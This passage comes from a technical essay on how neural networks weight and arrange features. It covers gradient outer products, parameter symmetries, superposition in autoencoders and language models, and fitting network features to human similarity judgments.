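In a rich network, the first layer changes which differences between inputs count. Its table of connections, $W_1$, plays the part of $M$ in the comparison with fixed-basis models, so the full weight matrix is $W_1^\top W_1$. (The units' nonlinearity then changes the distances further.)

Radhakrishnan and colleagues propose that training makes this matrix match another one, called the average gradient outer product:

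$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top.$$

Here $\nabla f(x_i)$ lists how much the output changes when each input value increases slightly. For any small step $z$, $z^\top G z$ is the average squared change in the output, so it is large for steps in directions that affect the output and small for steps in directions that don't. *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) describes multiplying the inputs by $G$ as a way to amplify important features and reduce the network's dependence on the rest.

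Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 classification problems and compared each layer's $W^\top W$ with the corresponding $G$. The median correlation was above 0.85. They also gave kernel machines a learned measure of similarity by alternating between training the machine and calculating $G$. This method performed better than existing methods on two large collections of data sets.

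$G$ contains no term for the correlation between features, so correlation can affect it only through the function that the network has learned so far. Suppose height and weight have a correlation of 0.97, as before, and a label depends only on height. A linear model trained from zero learns the direction in which height and weight vary together about 66 times as fast as the direction in which they differ. When it has learned 95% of the first direction, it has learned less than 5% of the second, and its coefficients for height and weight are about 0.50 and 0.45.

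| | squared length of (1, 1) under $G$ | squared length of (1, −1) under $G$ |
|---|---|---|
| joint direction 95% learned | 0.90 | 0.002 |
| end of training | 1 | 1 |

Partway through training, the model treats a tall, light animal and a short, heavy one as almost identical. If training continues long enough, the model learns to use height alone and the effect of the correlation disappears, but real training often stops well before that.

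A face-recognition network from Radhakrishnan and colleagues may be an example of this. It detected lipstick with 90.79% accuracy, but $G$ showed that it relied mainly on the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one person reduced accuracy by only 3.66 percentage points, while replacing the eyes reduced it by 27.22. Perhaps people who wear lipstick also tend to wear eye make-up, although the researchers didn't test this.

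Later work has made the relationship between $W_1^\top W_1$ and $G$ more exact and found its limits. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) takes $W_1^\top W_1$ to be proportional to the square root of $G$ in networks with one hidden layer. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, prove that for a linear network with $L$ layers of connections, balanced at the start,

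$$W_1^\top W_1 = G^{1/L}.$$

A step in the proof also gives the metric after $\ell$ layers, which is $G^{\ell/L}$. For $k$ copies of a feature, the earlier factor of $\sqrt{k}$ becomes $k^{\ell/L}$ in a deeper network, so correlated features gain more weight with each layer. With five layers of connections, four copies multiply the squared distance by about 1.3 in the first hidden layer and by about 3 in the fourth.

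Nonlinear networks don't always obey the rule. Tansley and colleagues give a simple counterexample with two independent inputs and the target $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$. A network with two hidden units can match this exactly by giving each input its own unit, which weights all directions equally. But both inputs affect the output whenever both are positive, so

$$G = \frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

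which gives the direction (1, 1) three times the weight of (1, −1). No power of this matrix is proportional to equal weighting. $G$ is therefore a useful guide to what a network is sensitive to, but it can't replace measuring the representation.

### The same function with different distances

The sum network and the difference network both solve XOR, but their hidden layers arrange the four inputs very differently. The table gives the squared distances between inputs in each hidden layer. The last column is for a copy of the difference network with a third hidden unit, $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$, whose output weight is zero.

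| | sum network | difference network | difference network with extra unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| (0, 0) and (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| (0, 0) and (1, 1) | 5 | 0 | 36 |
| (0, 1) and (1, 0) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 1) and (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| correlation with distances in sum network | 1 | −0.92 | 0.96 |
| variance explained by XOR | 9% | 33% | 3% |

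The sum and difference networks give different outputs for inputs such as (0.5, 0.5), so strictly speaking they compute different functions. The extra unit, however, does not change the output for any input, yet it raises the correlation with the sum network from −0.92 to 0.96 and reduces the share of variance that XOR explains from 33% to 3%.

In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) work out how far such changes can go in networks with one hidden layer. They study parameter symmetries, which are changes to a network's connections that leave its output the same for every input. For example, one can add units whose effects on the output cancel or are zero, as in the table, or replace a unit with several copies whose combined effect equals the original's. With rectified linear units, one can also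 multiply a unit's incoming connections by any positive number and divide its outgoing ones by the same number.

All the symmetries they consider affect the hidden activity in just three ways, by adding, duplicating or rescaling the units' responses. If $v_j$ lists the response of unit $j$ to each input, the table of inner products between inputs, which determines all their distances, is

$$H^\top H = \sum_j v_j v_j^\top.$$

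Rescaling can multiply each term by any positive number, so two networks can compute the same function even though a unit's response gets almost all of the weight in one and almost none in the other.

Theiss and colleagues prove that when networks of rectified linear units compute the same function, their possible similarity scores with a fixed reference, such as a brain recording, span a wider range as the number of hidden units grows. The range stops growing at a limit that doesn't depend on the function. If the number of test inputs is at most one more than the number of values in each input, this limit is usually as wide as possible, so networks that compute the same function can have correlations arbitrarily close to 1 or −1 with any reference. For 100 photographs with thousands of pixels each, 4,949 hidden units beyond the minimum would be enough to reach the limit.

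These are proofs about which networks can exist, and ordinary training might never produce the extreme ones. But training does produce some variation. When Theiss and colleagues trained networks with two hidden units on XOR from random starting points, gradient descent found six different solutions. These formed two families whose similarity tables were almost uncorrelated. Hermann and Lampinen had earlier compared pairs of image networks trained on the same task. The correlation between the two networks' sets of distances averaged 0.62 for shape and 0.41 for texture.

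Trained networks also contain variance that can't affect their outputs. The network with an easy and a hard feature had 64 units in its last hidden layer but only two outputs, so, as Lampinen and colleagues note, all but two dimensions of that layer must be irrelevant to its behaviour. Within the relevant dimensions, the size of a feature's representation was a poor guide to its influence on the output. The researchers could reverse the network's answer on the hard feature by adding a smaller vector to the hidden activity than they needed for the easy one. The hard feature spanned a shorter distance, but the output was more sensitive to changes along it.

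Distances are more informative about the computation if something keeps the connections small. Theiss and colleagues consider the version of a network with the smallest possible sum of squared connections. Under fairly mild conditions, this version has only one possible set of distances, however many spare hidden units are available. Units that contribute nothing to the output disappear, and each remaining response is weighted in proportion to the product of the strengths of its incoming and outgoing connections, which measures its contribution to the function. Weight decay, which penalizes large connections during training, pushes networks toward this version, though not necessarily all the way.

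Applying this rule to the last column of the XOR table would remove the extra unit and restore the proportions of the original difference network. XOR would then explain 33% of the variance again, although the network computes only XOR. Even in a network without extra units, the weights reflect the intermediate features that the hidden units use, here "$x_1$ exceeds $x_2$" and "$x_2$ exceeds $x_1$". These may not be the features a researcher has chosen to measure.

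## How are correlated features arranged when a network has too few dimensions?

Most of the networks discussed so far had enough hidden units to give every feature its own direction, but a language model probably doesn't. The vector it passes from layer to layer has a few thousand entries, and text can have far more properties than that. A space has only as many perpendicular directions as dimensions, so if a network represents more features than it has dimensions, some of their directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition.

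In small experimental networks with very few dimensions, features that occur together have neighboring directions or merge. With more dimensions, their directions are farther apart, and with enough dimensions, the directions can show no sign of the correlation.

### Signal and interference

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied the problem with small autoencoders, networks that have to reproduce their input after passing it through a narrower layer. The input lists the values $f_1, \dots, f_d$ of $d$ features. Each feature has a direction $w_i$ in a hidden layer with only $m$ dimensions, and the hidden activity is the sum $h = \sum_i f_i w_i$. The network then reads each feature back along the same direction, which makes it a "tied" autoencoder:

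$$\hat f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\lVert w_i\rVert^2 f_i + \sum_{j\neq i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,f_j + b_i\Big).$$

The first term is the signal, and the second is the interference that other features add to the readout because their directions overlap with $w_i$. The bias $b_i$ is a learned constant.

Suppose two features share a single dimension, with $w_1 = 1$, $w_2 = -1$ and no bias. If only the first is present, the readouts are 1 and −1, and the ReLU sets the second to 0. The same happens with the roles swapped if only the second is present. If both are present, they cancel, and the network recovers neither. Opposite directions therefore suit features that rarely occur together, and are the worst choice for features that usually do.

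The ReLU is essential here. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, note that as two such features become rarer, a ReLU readout can recover both almost perfectly, while a linear readout always misses at least half of the variance of each. For linear units and independent, equally important features, the error is roughly

$$\sum_i \left(1-\lVert w_i\rVert^2\right)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j}(w_i\cdot w_j)^2.$$

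Representing more features reduces the first sum, but any overlap between them increases the second, so storing more features than it has dimensions never lowers a linear network's loss. With a ReLU, a negative overlap adds nothing to the loss as long as only one of the two features is present.

A network can store more features when each one is present less often. Elhage and colleagues gave a network two hidden dimensions to represent five features of unequal importance. When the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

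### Pairs that occur together

The same researchers then added correlations between features. Correlated features were always present or absent together, though their exact values varied independently. At most one feature in an anticorrelated pair was present at a time.

Given two pairs of features and two hidden dimensions, the network put the features in each pair in opposite directions when they were anticorrelated, and at right angles when they were correlated. At right angles, the two features in a pair didn't interfere with each other. With two sets of ten correlated features in ten dimensions, the directions within each set were almost perpendicular, and nearly all the overlap was between features from different sets.

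Two dimensions are too few to represent three correlated pairs of features without interference between the pairs. The network arranged the six features as a hexagon, with the members of each pair next to each other. Each feature then raises its partner's readout, which causes less error than lowering it because the partner is normally present too.

With even fewer dimensions, the network merges the pair, representing the sum of the two features and discarding their difference. For example, if both directions are $1/\sqrt{2}$ in a single dimension, the network reconstructs values of 1 and 1 correctly, but reconstructs values of 1 and 0.5 as 0.75 each. With the three correlated pairs, merging depended on how often the features were present. All six features stayed distinct when each pair was present less than about 5% of the time, two pairs merged at 15–20%, and all three merged at 25%. When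 the features were present at least half the time, the solution was principal component analysis.

Elhage and colleagues concluded that superposition and principal component analysis are complementary strategies, and that rarity favours superposition while correlation favours principal component analysis. When two correlated features are merged, one general dimension replaces two specific ones. But in the toy models a correlated feature got its own perpendicular direction whenever there was space for one, which suggests that correlated features overlap only when the network runs out of room.

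### When interference helps

Researchers have found related features clustered together in language models, and the months of the year arranged in a circle. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson et al., 2026) argues that the toy models missed these patterns because their correlations were too simple. In real text, words vary together in large overlapping groups, so a fairly small number of principal components accounts for much of the variance. Interference can then help, because the other words in a passage are evidence about whether a given word is there.

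The linear case shows how this works. The best linear autoencoder projects its input onto the $m$ leading principal components. (The bias takes care of the averages, so $f_i$ here means a feature's deviation from its mean.) If $\varepsilon_i = f_i - \hat f_i$ is the remaining error, rearranging the reconstruction formula gives

$$\text{interference}_i = \left(1-\lVert w_i\rVert^2\right) f_i - \varepsilon_i.$$

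If the features vary in no more than $m$ dimensions, the error is zero, and the interference supplies exactly the part of each feature that its own signal leaves out.

The table of animals and plants has this property. Its seven features vary along only three modes, so three hidden dimensions are enough to reproduce it perfectly. The direction for "moves" then has a squared length of 1/3. The correct value of "moves" for the canary is 1/2 above the average, and the canary's moving contributes 1/6 of a unit to this. The other 1/3, two-thirds of the total, is interference from other features: 1/6 from having no roots, and 1/6 in total from flying, not swimming and having neither bark nor petals.

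With real text, the match is only approximate, and the leftover error can make the readout positive for absent words. A ReLU with a negative bias can remove these false positives, so the two mechanisms can work together in one network, even for the same word.

Weight decay favours the projection because it needs smaller connections. To recover a feature while filtering out interference, a network needs a direction of about length one for that feature, so the sum of squared connections is close to the number of features, $d$. For a projection, the sum is exactly the number of dimensions, $m$. In the table this is 3 instead of 6 (the bias alone can supply "grows"), and for 10,000 words in 200 dimensions it is 200 instead of up to 10,000. This argument compares only the sums, and training favours the solution with the smaller sum only if it also reconstructs the data reasonably well. Prieto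 and colleagues say they can't yet specify exactly when each mechanism dominates.

For a linear tied autoencoder, one can also calculate what the penalty does to the weight of each dimension. If training minimizes the average squared error plus $\gamma$ times the sum of squared connections, the squared distance along a mode with variance $\lambda$ shrinks by the factor

$$p = 1 - \frac{\gamma}{2\lambda},$$

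or to nothing if this is negative. Weak modes shrink the most. In the table, the animal–plant mode has a variance of 0.75 and the two finer modes have 0.25 each.

| | weight of animal–plant dimension |
|---|---|
| raw features | 60% |
| three hidden dimensions, no penalty | 60% |
| three hidden dimensions, $\gamma = 0.25$ | 71% |
| one hidden dimension | 100% |

Having too few dimensions or a penalty on connections can thus give a shared dimension more weight than it has in the raw features. Without either, this network keeps the relative weights of the dimensions in its input.

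### Twelve features around a circle

Prieto and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial data with 12 features, one for each month. Each example had a random position in the year, and features near that position were much more likely to be present. Neighbouring months therefore often occurred together, while opposite months hardly ever did.

With fewer than six hidden dimensions, an autoencoder with a ReLU arranged the month features in a circle, as principal component analysis does. In a linear projection to two dimensions, the overlap between months $i$ and $j$ is $\tfrac{1}{6}\cos(30^\circ(i-j))$. The readout for a month therefore weights that month by 0.17, each of its neighbours by 0.14, and the opposite month by −0.17. January's readout depends almost as much on whether February is present as on whether January is.

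With six or more dimensions, the linear autoencoder still followed the principal components, but the ReLU autoencoder switched to arranging features in opposite pairs. Six dimensions are exactly enough for six pairs, one per dimension. At twelve dimensions, every feature had its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. The angles below are for idealized versions of the three arrangements.

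| Hidden dimensions | Arrangement | January and February | January and July |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | circle | 30° | 180° |
| 6 | opposite pairs | 90° | 180° |
| 12 | one dimension each | 90° | 90° |

The positive correlation between neighbouring months affects the angles only in the network with the fewest dimensions. At six dimensions, the arrangement reflects the calendar only in that months half a year apart point in opposite directions, and at twelve it doesn't reflect the calendar at all. Data with correlations in the shape of a sphere or a figure of eight gave similar results: the two autoencoders' arrangements agreed at two or three dimensions and diverged at higher numbers.

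The relationship between the directions of features disappears, but the distances between items can still reflect the correlation. With twelve dimensions, the hidden layer copies the input, so two examples from January are still closer together than an example from January and one from July. A principal component analysis of the hidden activity would still produce the circle, even though an analysis of the connections would not. A circle in a network's activity therefore does not prove that the features overlap.

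### Ten thousand words

For their main experiment, Prieto and colleagues took the 10,000 most frequent words in text from Wikipedia, leaving out very common ones such as prepositions, and recorded which of them appeared in each block of 20 lines or paragraphs. This gave about 1.6 million training samples and 180,000 for validation. Unlike with a language model, the researchers knew what all the features were and how strongly they were correlated.

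With 200 hidden dimensions, the directions for the words formed clusters such as verbs, proper names and sports. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay, as expected from the argument about connection size. The evidence for the clusters comes mostly from UMAP plots, which keep close neighbours together but can distort larger distances, so it doesn't show how much weight any shared dimension had.

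In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order when projected onto their first two principal components. This matches how often the words occur together, since January occurs more often with February and December than with August. A linear decoder could recover which months were present with an $R^2$ of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. Two dimensions couldn't hold twelve words that accurately, so the circle must be the most prominent part of a representation that also uses other dimensions to distinguish the months.

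Interference from related words often helped the network reconstruct "Christmas". When "Christmas" was the only word in the input, the network reconstructed it at 0.2 instead of 1. Words like "December" raised this value, and in 81% of the validation samples that contained "Christmas", the surrounding words improved its reconstruction. If all the months were present, their contributions almost cancelled out, so a list of months didn't produce a false "Christmas". "Beatles" depended even more on context. The network could barely reconstruct it alone, but achieved an $R^2$ above 0.5 on real text.

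This kind of storage works poorly when a word appears with words it doesn't usually accompany. A feature can also have a sensible position without being represented well: words with an $R^2$ below 0.3 still fell into the right clusters. The position of a rare medical term may therefore reflect the words it usually appears with more than whether the term itself is present. An earlier section described the opposite case, in which a network could output a feature perfectly although the feature accounted for very little of the variance.

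Prieto and colleagues also counted how many words a linear decoder could recover, using an $R^2$ of 0.5 as the threshold. In a network with 800 dimensions, the 522 most frequent words passed, and another 4,073 needed a nonlinear decoder. The 522 words did not necessarily all benefit from correlation, because a word whose direction was almost perpendicular to the others would also pass. Some of the most frequent words may have such directions.

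Groups of words also lost their structure at different hidden-layer sizes. As Prieto and colleagues widened the hidden layer, the directions for the months became nearly perpendicular to one another while the Roman numerals from I to X were still in order. So the effect of correlation on a feature's direction depends on how much room that feature gets, as well as the size of the network. They also found clusters and circles with a second collection of text, and in a two-layer transformer whose task was to report which words had appeared so far.

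### Circles without correlation

Networks can also arrange things in a circle when nothing in the data is correlated. A well-known example is a network that learns to add numbers that wrap around after a limit, as hours do on a clock. Prieto and colleagues trained one on the numbers 0 to 112. Each pair of numbers appeared only once, so no two numbers occurred together more often than any others, but the network's vectors for the numbers still contained circles.

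One explanation for this distinguishes two kinds of feature. A presence-coding feature records whether something is there, such as the word "cat". There is no reason for its direction to lie near another feature's unless the two features are correlated and the network has too few dimensions. A value-coding feature records a quantity that the network needs for a calculation, such as a position or an angle. The addition network represents sines and cosines, and angles plotted by their sine and cosine lie on a circle.

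Another network was trained to classify which of eight directions one American city lies in from another. A probe trained on some of the cities could predict the coordinates of the rest from their vectors with an average $R^2$ of 0.98. The researchers then kept only the vector components that encoded coordinates and replaced the others with their averages. The network's accuracy on its task fell from 98% to 93%. When they removed only the coordinate components, it fell to 22%. For the addition network, accuracy fell from 100% to 94% and 3% respectively. The network was clearly using these dimensions, which it had learned because of its task.

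One way to tell the two kinds apart is to check whether an arrangement matches how often its features occur together. This works well for separate toy networks but could be inconclusive in a language model. For example, months that are close in the calendar are correlated, but a model that answers questions about dates may also need to calculate with their positions in the year, so either could explain why the months are arranged in calendar order.

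### Are language models short of room?

These results apply to language models only if the models have to share dimensions among many features. Much of the original evidence for this sharing, called superposition, came from neurons, the hidden units in a transformer's MLP layers. Many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity, and superposition was the leading explanation.

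*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata published by the interpretability company Goodfire in October 2026, argued that this evidence was a mistake. It reconsiders InceptionV1, an image network in which a car feature had appeared to spread across unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata, who helped find that circuit, now says that no later neuron uses the supposed combination. Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer had been interpretable, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data.

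Cammarata also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. In smaller versions, a single neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars. This resembles the way Rumelhart's network learned "animal" before "bird". Different kinds of car have wheels, windows and headlights in common, and a small network can represent these shared features without the details that distinguish one kind from another. This arrangement looks much less like the toy models' opposite pairs, which can combine unrelated features.

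For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main role and 7% have two related ones. This estimate is preliminary and depends on what counts as one role. A more systematic companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), examined a newer Qwen model and found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations increased the model's error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one that was far more important than the others. Written descriptions of the neurons were enough to distinguish passages that activate them from random text with 95% accuracy. The paper still describes some neurons as genuinely polysemantic.

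In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) examine what neurons add to a model's output. They report that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron responds to two seemingly unrelated inputs, the author of the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, but it promotes the name "John" in both cases.

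Defenders of superposition can reply that looking at neurons is the wrong way to test for it. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* treats superposition and neuron polysemanticity as separate claims, and Shi and colleagues define superposition by the directions of features for the same reason. If two features have perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the neurons, both neurons respond to both features, but the directions don't overlap. Directions can also overlap when each neuron has one clear meaning, as they must if 1,000 such neurons write to a stream with 100 dimensions.

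In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in MLP neurons. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. The paper also cites *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026), whose method for splitting a network's connections into components found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that those layers contain many more features than neurons.

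Interference in the stream can still make a model with clean neurons hard to understand. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, point out that even perfectly identified features would have to communicate through the stream's limited dimensions. Two features that never occur together can then appear strongly connected only because their directions overlap. In earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same group found many connections between features that were never active together in millions of words of text.

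The number of active neurons is a further difficulty. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied Goodfire's 2.9% limit to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token (a word or part of a word) fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. An explanation that involves 286,000 neurons isn't easy to follow, even if each neuron is easy to understand. These counts of active neurons don't show whether any of them have unrelated meanings.

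Theoretical arguments for superposition mostly show what is possible. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that the number of features a layer can store for a linear readout can grow exponentially with the layer's width, provided that few are active at once. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* proposes that superposition helps explain why larger models make fewer errors. (Hewitt raises a more basic doubt in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), with experiments in which adding the same vector at four different strengths steers a model toward four different tasks.)

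Models know more facts than they have neurons, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that each fact has its own direction. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to build an MLP layer that stores facts about as compactly as information theory allows. That limit depends on the number of connections, and each neuron has thousands. Shone and Dunlap found that facts in a real model were spread over many neurons, but that those neurons generally represented related concepts. A model can therefore combine neurons to recall a fact without having a separate direction for it.

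The recent work makes it doubtful that networks routinely pack unrelated features into the same neurons. It is compatible with the overlap that Prieto and colleagues describe, in which related features share dimensions. The clusters and circles in their two-layer transformer were in the residual stream, where Linsefors also expects compression. Confirming such overlap is harder in a large model than in a network trained on lists of words, because nobody has a list of the large model's true features to compare with their directions.

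## Do learned representations predict human similarity judgments better than fixed ones?

Networks trained on photographs predict people's similarity judgments better than older formulas for comparing images do. To test this, researchers measure the distance between two pictures in a large network's representation and compare it with how similar people find them, which they can do without knowing the network's true features. The predictions often improve considerably when researchers refit the weights of the network's features to human judgments, so training seems to supply useful dimensions more reliably than human-like weights.

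### Freezing a network and refitting its weights

For the standard test, researchers show pictures to a trained network and record the activity of one layer, usually the last one before the output. If $f_{ik}$ is the activity of unit $k$ for picture $i$, they can calculate the similarity of pictures $i$ and $j$ in three ways:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_k f_{ik} f_{jk}, \qquad s_{ij} = \sum_k w_k f_{ik} f_{jk}, \qquad s_{ij} = \sum_{k,l} W_{kl} f_{ik} f_{jl}.$$

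The formula on the left uses the features unchanged. The middle one gives each feature a fitted weight, and the one on the right uses a full fitted matrix, which in most versions is equivalent to applying a linear map to the features before comparing them. Researchers fit the weights to some of the human judgments and test the predictions on the rest.

The network's connections are frozen throughout, so its learned basis becomes a fixed one. The middle formula is the one from additive clustering. The test compares fixed-basis models whose features come from different sources, such as a trained network, an untrained network, or the image's pixels. Only the full matrix can produce new dimensions, and it builds them from the network's existing ones.

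### Ratings of animals, furniture and fruit

Peterson and colleagues collected similarity ratings from 0 to 10 for every pair within six sets of 120 photographs. They compared the ratings with several image networks, and VGG, a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, matched them best. The table gives the reliability of people's ratings, followed by the share of variance in those ratings that VGG explained.

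| Pictures | Reliability of ratings | Features as they stand | Refitted weights | Refitted weights, new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| animals | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| automobiles | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| mixed objects | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| furniture | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| fruits | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| vegetables | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.35 |

Refitting raised the average score from 0.37 to 0.68, but the pairs used for scoring contained pictures that had also appeared in other pairs during fitting. When the researchers scored only pairs of pictures that had not been used in fitting, the average was 0.49, so about two-fifths of the gain remained.

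Refitting the weights also recovered almost all of the distinct animal clusters and sensible family tree found in people's ratings. Neither appeared in the network's unweighted similarities. The network must already have contained the information about animal groups, but with too little weight to show up in the overall similarities. Lampinen and colleagues found the same gap between decodability and weight for hard features.

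VGG has no particular reason to weight its features as people do when they compare fruit. It has to distinguish a thousand kinds of object, 120 of which are breeds of dog. Peterson and colleagues compare refitting to the attention weights in Nosofsky's model, which also change with the task. In keeping with this, the fitted weights were of little use outside the set they came from. Weights fitted to animals explained only 2% of the variance for furniture, compared with 19% without any fitting. (Another reason may be that 120 pictures of animals contain little information about most of the 4,096 features.)

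Peterson and colleagues first rescaled every unit to have the same variance, so the scores for the features before refitting don't quite measure the weights that training had set. After rescaling, no unit counts for more than another, but a dimension still gets extra weight if many units vary along it together, as duplicated features do in a fixed-basis model. Refitting can correct this repetition and also adapt the features to the task.

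A further experiment tested the weights on 120 new pictures from each set. The researchers used the network's similarities to divide the pictures into two, three or four groups, which participants then had to learn. Participants learned the groups more accurately when the similarities used refitted weights, so the weights had captured something beyond the original ratings.

Peterson and colleagues also fitted weights to five sets at once and report scores of 0.53 to 0.63 for leaving out the sixth. These scores may measure the fit to the five remaining sets rather than predictions for the omitted one. The score for fruit, 0.63, would be surprisingly high for a prediction because it exceeds the reliability of the fruit ratings. The scores, which are lowest for animals, also rank the six sets in the reverse of their order in the table's column for refitted weights, as one would expect if they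 measured the fit to the other five.

### Distorted patches and birds

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) studied much smaller differences in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. People saw a small patch of a photograph and two altered versions, which might be blurred, noisy or shifted, and chose the version closer to the original. The data set contains 484,000 judgments from this task and a related one.

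Distances in three image-classification networks agreed with people's similarity judgments 67.0% to 68.9% of the time. Pixel-by-pixel distance, a fixed-basis model with equal weights, scored 63.2%, and two standard measures of image quality scored 63.1% and 63.8%. The score for agreement among people was 73.9%. Networks with random connections did little better than the older measures, so the advantage came mainly from training. Networks trained without category labels, such as those that learned by solving jigsaw puzzles made from images, did about as well as the classification networks.

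Refitting helped much less here than it had for Peterson and colleagues. On images from real image-processing software, it added only 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points. Retraining the whole network on the judgments worked best for the types of distortion it was trained on, but made it worse at predicting judgments of the software's images. For those images, keeping the basis the network had learned for another purpose worked better than changing it to fit human judgments.

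*Transforming Neural Network Visual Representations to Predict Human Judgments of Similarity* (Attarian, Roads and Mozer, 2020) found a much larger benefit from refitting. It used 112,784 comparisons of bird pictures, in which people chose which of two pictures was more similar to a third. VGG's original features predicted 67.8% of the choices. Fitting one weight per feature raised this to 78.0%, and fitting a full matrix raised it to 90.3%. The best matrices also allowed similarity to be asymmetric, as in Tversky's example, where people judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea.

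Attarian and colleagues argue that it makes little sense to weight individual units, because the output layer could compensate for any rotation of the layer before it, which would make the units an arbitrary basis. This argument is a little too strong for VGG, whose units can't have negative activity. Most rotations would produce negative values, so the network could not have learned them. But VGG's units still may not match the dimensions people use, and a full matrix can correct for that.

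The 90.3% figure should be interpreted cautiously, though, because the study used 208 pictures, each described by up to 4,096 numbers. With so many more numbers than pictures, a full matrix can almost certainly reproduce any table of similarities among those pictures, regardless of what the network had learned about birds. Predicting new comparisons of the same pictures therefore tests the consistency of people's choices as much as the quality of the network's features. Accuracy was lower for pictures not used in the fitting, although the full matrix still did better than separate weights.

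### Dimensions learned from people

Researchers can also learn the dimensions from human judgments. In an odd-one-out task, people see three pictures and choose the one least like the other two. Hebart and colleagues (2020) used 1.46 million such choices to describe 1,854 kinds of object with 49 dimensions, most of which are easy to name. No object has a negative value on any dimension, so similarity comes only from properties that two objects share.

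A linear map can predict these 49 values from an image network's activity. For new pictures of varied objects, similarities calculated from the predicted values correlated with people's judgments at up to about 0.86. Within a single category, such as furniture or fruit, the correlation was never higher than 0.54. The choices that produced the 49 dimensions mostly involved very different objects, such as an aardvark, an ambulance and a bed. Dimensions that separate those objects are of limited help in comparing two chairs.

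Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, asked which dimensions different networks share. For each of 162 image networks, they split the similarities between 22,248 pictures into 50 non-negative dimensions. They then looked for each dimension's closest match in every other network and scored how well the matches agreed. A score near 1 means that the dimension reappeared almost unchanged in all the other networks, and a score near 0 means that the matches were no better than chance.

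The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Untrained networks scored close to the minimum, so the shared dimensions come from training. Network size, accuracy and type of architecture didn't explain the differences between trained networks. The training task made some difference. Among networks with the same architecture and training pictures, those that classified objects had the most widely shared dimensions, and one that removed noise from images had the least widely shared. People found 78% of the least shared dimensions impossible to interpret, but only 4% of the most shared ones, which usually grouped objects by kind.

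The more widely shared half of each network's dimensions also predicted more human choices in the odd-one-out task, 42% compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for chance. But how widely networks shared a dimension had almost no relationship to its size (the typical correlation within a network was 0.08). Mahner and colleagues measured size by how much worse they could reconstruct a network's similarities without the dimension.

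This result doesn't fit well with a simple extension of the theory of coherent covariation. Kinds of object differ in whole sets of features at once, so the theory correctly predicts that many networks will learn dimensions for them. It would also predict that those dimensions have the most weight, and they didn't. The test isn't decisive, because a non-negative decomposition tends to break a broad contrast, such as animals against plants, into several smaller parts. But it does show that researchers can't identify the dimensions most relevant to people just by picking the largest ones.

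### Rocks, words and colour

Newer models can also rate similarity when prompted. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and other models that accept images and text rate the similarity of all 64,620 pairs of 360 rock pictures. They used multidimensional scaling to turn each model's ratings into an eight-dimensional space, then rotated and rescaled it to match dimensions that people had rated. GPT-4o's dimensions correlated with the human ratings at 0.93 for lightness, 0.91 for shininess and 0.86 for grain size, but only 0.32 for red–green hue.

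Because of the rescaling step, these correlations don't measure how much weight each dimension carries. In a second, more informative test, Sanders and colleagues used the spaces in Nosofsky's model, without adjustable attention weights, to predict how people had learned to classify 120 of the rocks.

| Source of the space | Variance explained | With attention weights and five extra rated dimensions |
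|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's ratings | 89.5% | 92.8% |
| people's ratings | 83.5% | 92.1% |
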